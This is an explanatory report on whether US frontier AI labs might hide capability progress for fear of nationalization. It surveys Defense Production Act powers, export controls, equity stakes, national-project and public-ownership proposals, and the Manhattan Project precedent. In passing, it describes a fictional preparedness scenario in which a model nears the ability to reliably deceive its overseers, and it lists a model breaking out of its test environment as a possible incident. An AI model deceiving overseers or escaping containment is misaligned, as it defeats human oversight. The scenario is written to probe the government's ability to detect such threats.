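# Would AI labs hide their progress for fear of nationalization?

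## What does it mean for a government to nationalize an AI lab?

A government nationalizes a private company or industry when it takes ownership or command of it. The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, have some reason to consider this possibility because their models now matter for cyber operations, intelligence and military planning. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. A lab that expected the government to take control once its models became powerful enough might hide what they can do. But it might do better by telling officials how important it is to national security and getting contracts, permits and protection in return.

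In hard nationalization, the most extreme form, the state takes ownership or direct command of a company. In soft nationalization, the company keeps its owners, but the state gains control over its decisions through reporting duties, contracts, licences or priority orders. "Takeover" here covers hard nationalization and any soft form strong enough to move the main decisions about a model out of the lab's hands. The analyst Paul Triolo argues in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, 2026) that the word "nationalization" obscures the real issue of who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides on its release.

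The question is most pressing in the United States, where most of the leading private labs are. China's government already steers its labs through model registration, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms. Triolo concludes that the government therefore has less need to seize one.

### The steps of state control

The steps below are ordered from lightest to heaviest. A government can skip some or take several at once.

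| Step | What the lab loses | Legal power the US government would use |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting | The choice to stay silent about training runs and test results | Information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act |
| Pre-release access | Sole knowledge of a new model, and some say over its launch date | None that compels it; voluntary agreements with agencies |
| Dependence on state contracts | Freedom to refuse uses it objects to | Purchasing rules, and the power to label a supplier a security risk |
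| Priority orders | The choice of which customer comes first, and perhaps on what terms | Title I of the Defense Production Act |
| Export licences | The choice of foreign customers, and of foreign staff for a project | Export control law, which the Commerce Department administers |
| Equity stake | Part of its profits and, with voting or veto shares, part of its decisions | A negotiated purchase |
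| Seizure | The company | An act of Congress, with compensation |

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law passed in 1950, gives the president wide authority over private industry in the name of national defence. Its Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. President Biden relied on that title in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to report on their training activities, their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump has since rescinded the order. A reporting duty leaves a lab free to build and sell what it likes, but makes it illegal to withhold required results that the lab could otherwise have chosen to keep private.

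Pre-release access lets officials run the model themselves instead of relying on the lab's account of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests models from several labs by agreement. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window for such access and rejected any licensing scheme. The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure, since The Cairo Review essay cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access even if no rule requires it. A lab that grants access gives up its private knowledge of the model and some control over when to release it, because officials who dislike what they find can ask for a delay.

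A government that buys a lot from a lab can set terms. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts include standard wording permitting "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its contract's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Lawfare, Anthropic would continue serving the military during a six-month transition. The government's power here is mostly that of any large customer, but it is stronger because the government can also label a company unsafe to buy from.

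Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the president two powers, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one lets him require a company to fill a defence order before any other. An AI lab would have to process the government's requests first, but the government would get the same product as everyone else. Agencies use this power routinely, for software as well as hardware. The stronger power lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Presidents used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Otherwise it has seen little use, and the courts have hardly tested it.

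It is hard to say whether the government could order a lab to supply something it does not sell. The Pentagon raised this question in February 2026, when it threatened to use the DPA to obtain Anthropic's model, Claude, on its own terms. If the government ordered a model without the usage limits in a lab's contracts, it would argue that the weights are the same and only the terms of sale differ. The lab would answer that the limits are part of the service, that nobody can buy the model without them, and that the order therefore demands a new product. A Commerce Department regulation helps the lab, because by default it lets a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. The breadth of the allocation clause helps the government, and Rozenshtein thinks it arguably gives the government the stronger case. The government would have a weaker case for ordering a lab to retrain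 the model to remove its safety behaviour, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and compelling a company to make one raises unsettled questions about free speech under the First Amendment.

Refusing an order carries criminal penalties, so a lab would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. More importantly, Rozenshtein observes that the government need not win such a case. A credible threat may be enough to change what a company does, and legal uncertainty makes the threat more useful.

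According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I of the DPA requires a finding that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. The report also describes a pending bill that would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The DPA also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and its latest expiry date was 30 September 2026. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted a stopgap funding bill with a section to extend the act, and President Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s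 TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that the law extends expiring programmes to 11 December 2026. If the final text kept the DPA section, the strongest compulsory power on the list has only a short extension.

**Export licences.** Under US export control law, companies need a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which ones. In June 2026 the government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, according to Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A lab under such controls loses foreign customers for as long as they last.

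Export controls also apply to sharing technology within the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country is legally treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Showing someone a design or explaining it in conversation can count as a release. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or people with refugee or asylum status. If the government placed a lab's training methods under control, the lab might need licences before some of its own researchers could keep working with them. This would quickly affect a lab that recruits worldwide. The regulations mostly exempt published information, which gives labs an odd incentive to publish their methods, since secret ones can require a licence.

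**Equity stakes.** The government can buy shares in a lab. A small holding gives it influence and a portion of the profits, a "golden share" gives it a veto over certain decisions, and a majority gives it control, as when the United States took most of General Motors in 2009. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, was reportedly discussing stakes with OpenAI and other major labs just ahead of their expected stock market listings (Zhang 2026, *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*). Such a purchase legally requires the company's consent, but a company that depends on the government for contracts and permits may find it hard to refuse.

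The president's power to nationalize a lab is weakest when it comes to seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from stopping production. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution to take the mills, and that Truman had neither. In a concurring opinion that became more influential than Black's, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when the president acts with the authorization of Congress and weakest when he acts against its will.

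The DPA of that time let the president requisition property, but Truman had not used this power, and his lawyers called its procedures too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the title granting it expire in 1953 and kept only the three titles that remain, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted to take a whole lab would have to find the power in another statute or ask Congress to pass a new one.

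The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation", which courts usually measure by market value. This makes seizure much less harmful to a lab's investors, provided the market knows what the lab has. The founders would still lose control of the technology, which money does not replace. Lighter steps, such as a reporting duty or a licence requirement, can also take away much of a lab's freedom, but courts rarely treat them as a taking of property, so the lab is seldom compensated.

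### Gradual control or a new Manhattan Project

Some writers expect the government to act far more abruptly, by gathering the leading researchers into a single secret programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The case for expecting gradual control instead rests on three claims about the US government and the AI industry.

Full nationalization would be very hard to carry out. Some of the most important AI research happens inside companies such as Google and Meta, each worth more than $1 trillion, where it is closely tied to the rest of the business. The government built the atomic bomb project largely from scratch, but it would have to separate an AI project from an existing industry with tens of thousands of participants, while facing shareholder resistance and long litigation.

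Another claim is that most American policymakers credit private competition for the country's lead over China, so officials who want to keep that lead would hesitate to remove the competitors who produced it. The general trend for forty years has also been towards more private involvement in public tasks.

The third claim, that the government can get what it wants without ownership, is the most important. The government could station permanent inspectors in a lab, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants. It could also take board seats, or require approval for large training runs, security clearances for key staff and a switch that lets an agency shut a model down. Each measure serves a security purpose, and the government can combine them as needed. If officials can decide who uses a dangerous model and keep it from China, owning the lab mostly adds legal problems.

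One objection is that this reasoning treats AI as an ordinary industry. If a government believed that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was close and could decide the country's fate, share prices and lawsuits would not stop it. It would find a legal way to take control, and the result would be nationalization in practice, whatever it was called. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how alarmed the government becomes and how quickly. Defenders of the gradual view reply that alarm takes time to spread through a political system. They expect officials to try lighter measures for several years, and they think whether those measures work will decide whether stronger ones follow.

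Events up to the autumn of 2026 fit the gradual view better. Washington has used purchasing terms, a threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, export controls and talks about equity, but it has not taken over any lab. These events are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real emergency, which is where the two sides differ.

Triolo describes the gradual view as a sequence of stages. The government first gains visibility into labs through reporting, model evaluations, disclosure of computing clusters and security requirements. Labs then operate with conditional permission, which gives the government access to training runs and a say over risky deployments and over who may use a model. In the third stage, operational integration, labs do classified development work, depend on defence contracts and give the government priority over computing capacity. Hard nationalization becomes a serious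 option only if these arrangements fail or a crisis intervenes. He thinks the most likely outcome for the United States resembles the defence industry, where private companies work under clearances and reporting duties, and the government has a right to priority in a crisis.

Events have been less orderly than this sequence. The government put export controls on one lab's models and discussed buying shares in others while federal access to new models was still voluntary. Triolo himself expects control to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, and he describes the temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model as the first real test of the system. This is worse for a lab than a predictable sequence, because the lab cannot work out in advance how the government will respond to a given disclosure.

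The Cairo Review essay names four events that could push Washington towards the heavier forms of control:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if the lab itself admits that general release would be unsafe.
- Officials lose visibility, because they learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
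- The military comes to depend on frontier models for targeting, cyber operations or strategic warning, and demands assured access and the right to override the company.
- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The top two entries give a lab opposite incentives. Announcing a dangerous capability gives officials evidence that justifies taking control, but hiding it could also justify control if they find out later, because they would have lost visibility into the lab's work. Fear of a takeover would therefore not necessarily lead a lab to secrecy. The lab has to weigh how likely discovery is and how much harsher the response would be after a cover-up.

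### What a lab could hide, and from whom

A frontier lab can keep much of what it knows about its models private. It could hide a training result, such as a new method that works much better than expected or a test score that crosses a danger threshold. It could hide an internal model, one that it uses but has not released. Rules that take effect at release do not apply to such a model, however capable it is. A lab could also hide an incident, such as a theft of model weights or a model breaking out of its test environment.

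The share of a lab's own research that AI systems carry out is the least visible of these facts and may be the most important. If AI does most of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up without outsiders seeing it in any released product. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which one generation of models makes a company's research two to three times faster, and the next makes it about ten times faster. Evaluations show that the new model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. Some employees are worried, but they do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The scenario is fiction, written to find gaps in the government's ability to detect such a threat. It illustrates how officials could fail to learn how much of the research AI was doing, even if nobody at the company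 tried to deceive them.

Concealment means withholding, delaying or understating what a lab knows, such as by reporting a test result after the model has shipped or leaving the worst result out of a summary. A lab that never runs a test has no result to conceal, although officials end up just as uninformed. Every lab also keeps its methods from rivals, so proof that a lab kept something secret is weak evidence of whether it feared a competitor, a lawsuit or the government.

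We can learn more about a lab's reasons for hiding its progress from whom it tells and whom it doesn't. Its possible audiences include the public, its rivals, Congress and the executive agencies, among them the intelligence services and the military. In selective disclosure, the lab tells one audience what it keeps from another. The June 2026 order creates a channel for this by letting labs show models to the government under confidentiality protections and classified testing, so officials learn what customers and competitors do not. Classified use of a model works in a similar way. Reports in early June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and the public learned of it only through the press.

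Instead of hiding its progress, a lab can advertise it, stressing and sometimes overstating what its models can do or how much national security depends on them. In the same month, one company can tell the Pentagon that its work is strategically important, give an intelligence agency a classified demonstration and keep quiet about an embarrassing incident to everyone else.

The agencies learn whatever a lab tells the public, but what it tells them in confidence may never become public. So a lab that mainly feared a takeover would have to hide its progress from everyone. A lab that tells the agencies about its progress but not the public or Congress is more likely to be worried about something else, such as regulation, competitors or its reputation.

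## Who has proposed a government AGI project, and does the Manhattan Project comparison hold?

People who call for a single government-led programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work) mostly worry about losing a race with China, while those who call for public ownership of the labs mostly worry about who will get the profits and the power. These plans would take different things from a lab, so what it could gain by hiding its progress depends on which plan it expects.

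### Plans for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AGI project in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He supports the idea, but the chapter is mainly a forecast of what officials will do once they understand the technology. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American officials played down the coronavirus at first, then shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars within weeks. He expects a few frightening events to cause a similar change on AI, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or proof that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs.

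Aschenbrenner doesn't think the government would need to literally nationalize the labs. They would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), perhaps through defence contracts or a joint venture with the cloud companies, and would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would pay for the chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". Their employers could return to developing civilian products once the most dangerous period was over. Shareholders might profit, but this arrangement counts as a takeover because the labs would no longer decide what to build.

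He puts most weight on security, arguing that no private company can stop a determined Chinese effort to steal its model weights, and that a theft would wipe out both the American lead and any safety precautions. He also argues that no chief executive should have sole command of what might be the world's most powerful weapon, and that competing startups won't slow down when a model starts to look unsafe. The security argument is the most persuasive, but it shows only that labs need the government's help to protect their weights. Intelligence agencies could give much of that help without merging the companies.

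*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security argument more bluntly, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. This is hard for outsiders to check. If politicians believed it, a lab that had suffered a theft would have a strong reason to hide it, because it would be the best available argument for taking the lab over.

The proposal with the most official standing asks for much less. It comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The report then lists two specific actions for Congress, which are to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with the leading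 AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to direct the defense secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority a defence order can have under the DPA.

Neither action would give the government shares in a lab or control over its decisions. A lab with a contract would gain a very large customer and earlier access to chips, but other labs might lose the chips they needed to the project. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a harsher version of this in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The government could use the DPA's power over materials and services to claim so much computing power that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model, and it would not have to nationalize any lab. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

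Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but she suggests ways to make such a project safer if it happens. The technical staff who work with a model will be the first to know that it has become dangerous, whoever employs them, so she wants them to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows one of a list of capabilities. For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a board with the legal power to stop the project, and a protected way for staff to dissent. A government that took over a lab would still have to worry about its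 own managers and scientists hiding bad news.

### Plans for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the shares would be worth about $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, initially about $350 billion, enough for more than $1,000 per person.

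According to its summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, with the tax due 90 days after the bill became law. Companies that combine AI with other business, such as Google and Meta, would have the same 90 days to split themselves up. To prevent evasion, the bill would require customers who bought more than $25 million of AI services to report the purchase to the tax authorities, and it would still tax a company that moved its headquarters abroad if Americans went on running it. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) quotes the summary as saying their job would be "to block decisions that hurt the American people". With exactly half the votes, they could block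 most decisions but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass any.

The bill has almost no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, an AFP report. Critics quoted there point out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders holds up as a model, caps its stake in any company at 10%. A smaller stake has much better prospects, because President Trump likes the idea too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

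The government may not stop at a small stake. It bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and by June 2026 the stake's value had risen from $10 billion to $50 billion, as the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan pointed out. Trump told *Fortune* that he "should have asked for more".

The labs may still welcome a small public stake, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5%. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that giving up a few per cent could protect a company politically, and might cost it less than antitrust action or a forced break-up. He thinks this protection is also the danger, because a government that owns part of a lab, buys from it and regulates it has less reason to investigate it. He therefore wants a separate fund to hold any shares without voting them.

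In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed nationalization for the opposite case, in which investors decide that OpenAI and Anthropic will never make enough money. Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that a frontier model loses its value within months, and that Chinese and open-source competitors give away models nearly as good. Under their proposal, Congress would run the two companies' research as national laboratories, and public utilities would run their data centres. Staff would get civil-service pay, and anyone who wanted more could leave. Such a loss of confidence looked unlikely that autumn, when the press reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion.

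Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who writes about the security services, went further than either Sanders. On 30 October 2026 he published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, in which he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid its industrialists so much when it nationalized their companies in the 1980s. Three days later he replied with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, arguing that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the DPA to take the companies. Confiscation without payment would almost certainly fail under current law, since neither the Fifth Amendment nor the DPA allows it.

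Other proposals since October have been milder. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* reports calls for golden shares and for a public role in computing and electricity, modeled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company of the 1930s. Senator Sanders, who had earlier proposed public ownership, proposed a bill that would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, halt advanced development until the department had written safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms for executives who broke the ban. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he means to revive the bill in the new Congress in January 2027. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists nationalization as one option for officials to study.

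A lab that wanted to avoid these plans would have to look at what sets each of them off.

| Plan | What would set it off | What the lab would gain by hiding a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's merged project | Officials come to believe that AGI is close | Time, until a leak or a rival's result convinces them anyway |
| The commission's programme | Congress decides to race China | Little; it might lose the contracts |
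| Senator Sanders's share tax | $200 million a year in AI sales | Nothing, unless it also stopped selling |
| Public agencies (Schneier and Sanders) | Investors abandon the company | Nothing; it would want to look as capable as possible |
| Ackerman's confiscation | A political movement strong enough to do it | Little; he thinks AI is already dangerous enough |

Only the first plan gives a lab a clear reason to understate what its models can do. Most of the ownership proposals respond to a company's size, wealth or failure, which a company preparing to sell shares to the public cannot easily hide.

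### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes all of these plans. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that hard and soft nationalization both rest on the mistaken belief that AI matters too much to leave to competition. He says markets find out which ideas work by letting many firms try different ones. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and politics would influence their choices. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

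A tax is a good answer to Senator Sanders, because it could pay for the same $1,000 cheques without giving politicians half the votes in every large AI company. It's a weaker answer to Aschenbrenner, because it wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights. The Center Square, a news service, quotes other critics who expect the bill to push AI companies abroad. The bill's rule against moving headquarters would cover existing firms, but it couldn't make founders start their next company in the United States.

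The main objection to a national project, as opposed to public ownership, is that it could provoke other countries into sabotaging it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if a government openly raced for superintelligence, its rivals would fear becoming powerless and have every reason to act first. They could start with spying and cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. The paper compares the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

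Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also fear a national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI catastrophe, and they favour an international halt. They compared a US national project with today's light regulation on four kinds of risk. They rated the risk of misuse low under a national project, and lower than under light regulation, because one well-guarded programme would keep dangerous models from terrorists. They rated the risks of war and of a bad regime becoming permanently entrenched high under a national project, and higher than under light regulation. They rated the risk of losing control to the AI high in both scenarios. These ratings are the two researchers' judgments and are not based on measurements.

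They also doubt that the standoff would be stable, because it requires each country to see how far the other has got. Security has to keep out terrorists but let rival governments look in. A lab worried about its own government might not consider that hiding a breakthrough well enough to fool Washington would probably hide it from Beijing too, and that a government that can't see its rival's progress may assume the worst.

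*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether a government would need a project. If AI is a general input, like electricity, that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and knowledge, the military can keep its particular uses secret without controlling the companies that supply the AI. Most military technology works this way. The atomic bomb was an exception, and Aschenbrenner would say superintelligence is one too.

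So far, the political half of his forecast has not come true. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the predictions as of 21 May 2026 and found most of the technical ones holding up. But no labs had merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the DPA to set up a project. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary, nonbinding commitment at the White House. Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so the forecast could still come true.

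### What the Manhattan Project did to private parties

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, he saw that a bomb might work if each split released enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. He asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who were both measuring those neutrons, not to publish. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team published in the spring of 1939, and Szilard and Fermi then gave up on secrecy and published too. That April, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

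While Szilard was urging physicists to keep quiet, he was also trying to get the government's attention. He drafted the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. The government did little at first. Fermi waited months to get $6,000, and an official committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

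American physicists agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers on fission. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the subject had disappeared from American journals. He concluded from this that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

Szilard, sometimes cited as the model of a scientist who hid dangerous knowledge, hid it from Germany but took it straight to his own government. He wanted the state to step in and pay, so fear of a takeover was not his motive.

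DuPont had the biggest part in the Manhattan Project of any private company. In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, asked it to design, build and operate the plants that would make plutonium, the largest of them at Hanford in Washington state. DuPont's managers were reluctant because they knew little about nuclear physics, an accident might ruin the company, and critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its profits from the First World War. They agreed on unusual terms. The government would pay every cost and cover the company against losses, and DuPont would take a fee of one dollar, give up any patents, and leave the atomic business after the war. It handed Hanford over to General Electric in 1946.

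The Manhattan Project hired its main contractors rather than nationalizing them, and DuPont kept its owners and its other businesses throughout. The private property the army seized was mostly land. Farmers around Hanford and Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, had to leave at short notice, often for less money than they thought their land was worth.

The state monopoly came afterwards, with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it ownership of all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. It banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making this material. It also made information about weapons and about producing or using fissile material "restricted data", whoever discovered it. Under this rule, which lawyers call "born secret", a physicist's private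 calculation could be secret from the moment she wrote it down.

Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954, once nuclear power looked like a future industry and the government wanted private money to build it. The new act let companies own and run licensed reactors and patent civilian inventions. The government owned the nuclear fuel until 1964. It has never let private companies own nuclear weapons, and the secrecy rules for weapons remained in force.

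### Where the comparison holds

The atomic precedent is a better guide to what could happen to a frontier lab's knowledge than to its ownership, because almost none of the conditions that made a state monopoly easy in the 1940s exist today.

In 1939 the important knowledge about nuclear fission belonged to university physicists in several countries, who had published most of it. No company had a working reactor for the government to take. Today private labs have the weights, the training methods and most of the people who understand them, and officials have to rely on what the labs show them. The labs therefore have much more to hide than the physicists did. They also have bargaining power, because the government couldn't quickly build a competitive model without their staff.

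The government could still copy the 1946 act and make certain training methods secret by law, whoever invented them. It wouldn't have to buy any companies, and it might not owe much compensation. A lab can now avoid most export controls on a method by publishing it. A born-secret rule would remove that option, so a lab that expected one might want to publish early.

The government paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or somewhat more than $30 billion today, whereas private investors pay for frontier AI. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, cites reports that Anthropic alone has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and that it can't cancel about 80% of this. Buying such a company at market value would be one of the largest purchases any government has made, so its owners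 have less reason to fear an outright seizure than DuPont's would have had. But a company with such large fixed bills can't easily survive a long interruption to its sales, which makes it more afraid of lighter measures like an export ban. It also needs outside investors, who want to know how good its models are, and securities law makes it risky to mislead them.

The 1946 nuclear monopoly put almost no one out of business, because in 1942 nobody was selling plutonium and uranium had only a small market, mainly for colouring glass and pottery. A similar law for AI would take away products that people and companies use every day, and voters would notice. Aschenbrenner accepts this and answers that the government would reserve only the military uses and the first development of superintelligence. He admits that this would still leave much more in private hands than the nuclear weapons programme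 does, where contractors make parts but may never possess a finished bomb. Public objections would protect a lab's released models better than its internal ones, because no customers would complain if officials took over a model that nobody outside the lab had used. A lab that kept its best system secret to avoid a takeover would give up this protection.

Foreign rivals make a takeover more tempting but less useful. The Manhattan Project's leaders feared a German bomb, though Germany had given up on a large bomb programme in 1942. Britain joined the American effort, and the United States was then the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. Schneier and Sanders put the Chinese and open-source models of 2026 only a few months behind the leaders. If that's right, a government that seized the top lab would gain a lead of only a few months, which it could easily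 lose while moving everyone to a new site. A lab with strong foreign competitors can therefore argue that disrupting it would be too risky for the country. That argument stops working if someone steals the lab's weights, because the lab will then seem responsible for its competitors catching up.

Staff are the hardest part of a lab for a government to take. The Manhattan Project's scientists worked under censorship and guard, but they were mostly civilians and could resign. Few did, because of the war. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had no bomb, and security officers suspected him of spying. Szilard irritated General Groves so much that Groves drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien for the rest of the war, but the secretary of war refused to approve it.

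AI researchers can leave for a rival, a startup or another country, and in peacetime it would be hard to stop them. A government that took over a lab against its employees' wishes might end up with the computers and the weights but few people who could improve them. Researchers' freedom to leave is probably a lab's best protection against seizure, but it also makes secrets hard to keep, because researchers who leave know what the models can do. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A lab that hid a breakthrough from the government would have to trust every researcher who knew about it, including those who later quit.

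## Why might fear of a takeover lead a lab to hide progress?

The argument for secrecy starts with a lab's ability to keep information to itself. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that trade-secret protection often blocks requests for a model's inner workings. A regulator, which must prove any breach, can then only observe how the model behaves on a limited set of tests.

For a lab that fears a takeover, the rest of the argument goes like this:

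1. Some fact about a model, such as a very high score on a test of hacking ability, would make officials more likely to take control if they knew it.
2. A takeover would cost the lab's leaders control of the technology.
3. The lab can keep the fact from officials for long enough to benefit.
4. If officials found out anyway, they would not react so much more harshly that the lab ended up worse off.
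5. Silence costs the lab less in lost sales, contracts and goodwill than it saves.

The idea that officials would respond to such news by seeking control has some support. The Cairo Review essay mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, though Triolo reads this as contingency planning, not an immediate plan. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nationalizing the labs is too clumsy to be realistic, particularly if AGI comes soon, but points to softer ways for a government to gain control, which a lab would also want to avoid. The argument is weaker on whether a lab could keep its progress secret for long and what it would give up to do so.

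### Who has made the argument about AI

*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the clearest published version of this argument. An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI progress becomes extremely fast because AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The post suggests that companies might hide one for fear that the government would nationalize them and take control of their models. The government would have a motive to do this, since someone could use such systems to seize power from it. The post also suggests that companies might hide progress to keep the government from drawing them into a secretive national-security project.

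The post also lists motives other than fear of the state. A company might want to stop competitors from racing harder, keep foreign spies away, or avoid a public panic that could lead the government to slow it down. It might also care less about selling its best model once that model was more useful for research. The post doesn't rank these motives, and it calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

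Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is often associated with the same worry but gives different reasons for it. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and he expects companies to keep AGI secret for longer. Their leaders would fear a public backlash, general chaos, and competitors racing harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear that someone would shut them down or slow them.

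Kokotajlo doesn't mention nationalization, and he predicts that the lab's leaders will bring in the White House, even if they are entirely selfish. If they didn't tell the president and an employee blew the whistle, the president might become alarmed and shut the project down. If he were already a partner, his first thought about the whistleblower would be "Traitor!" Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval, so telling the president removes much of the danger. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. But that was one part of the government hiding from another, which is different from a company hiding from the state.

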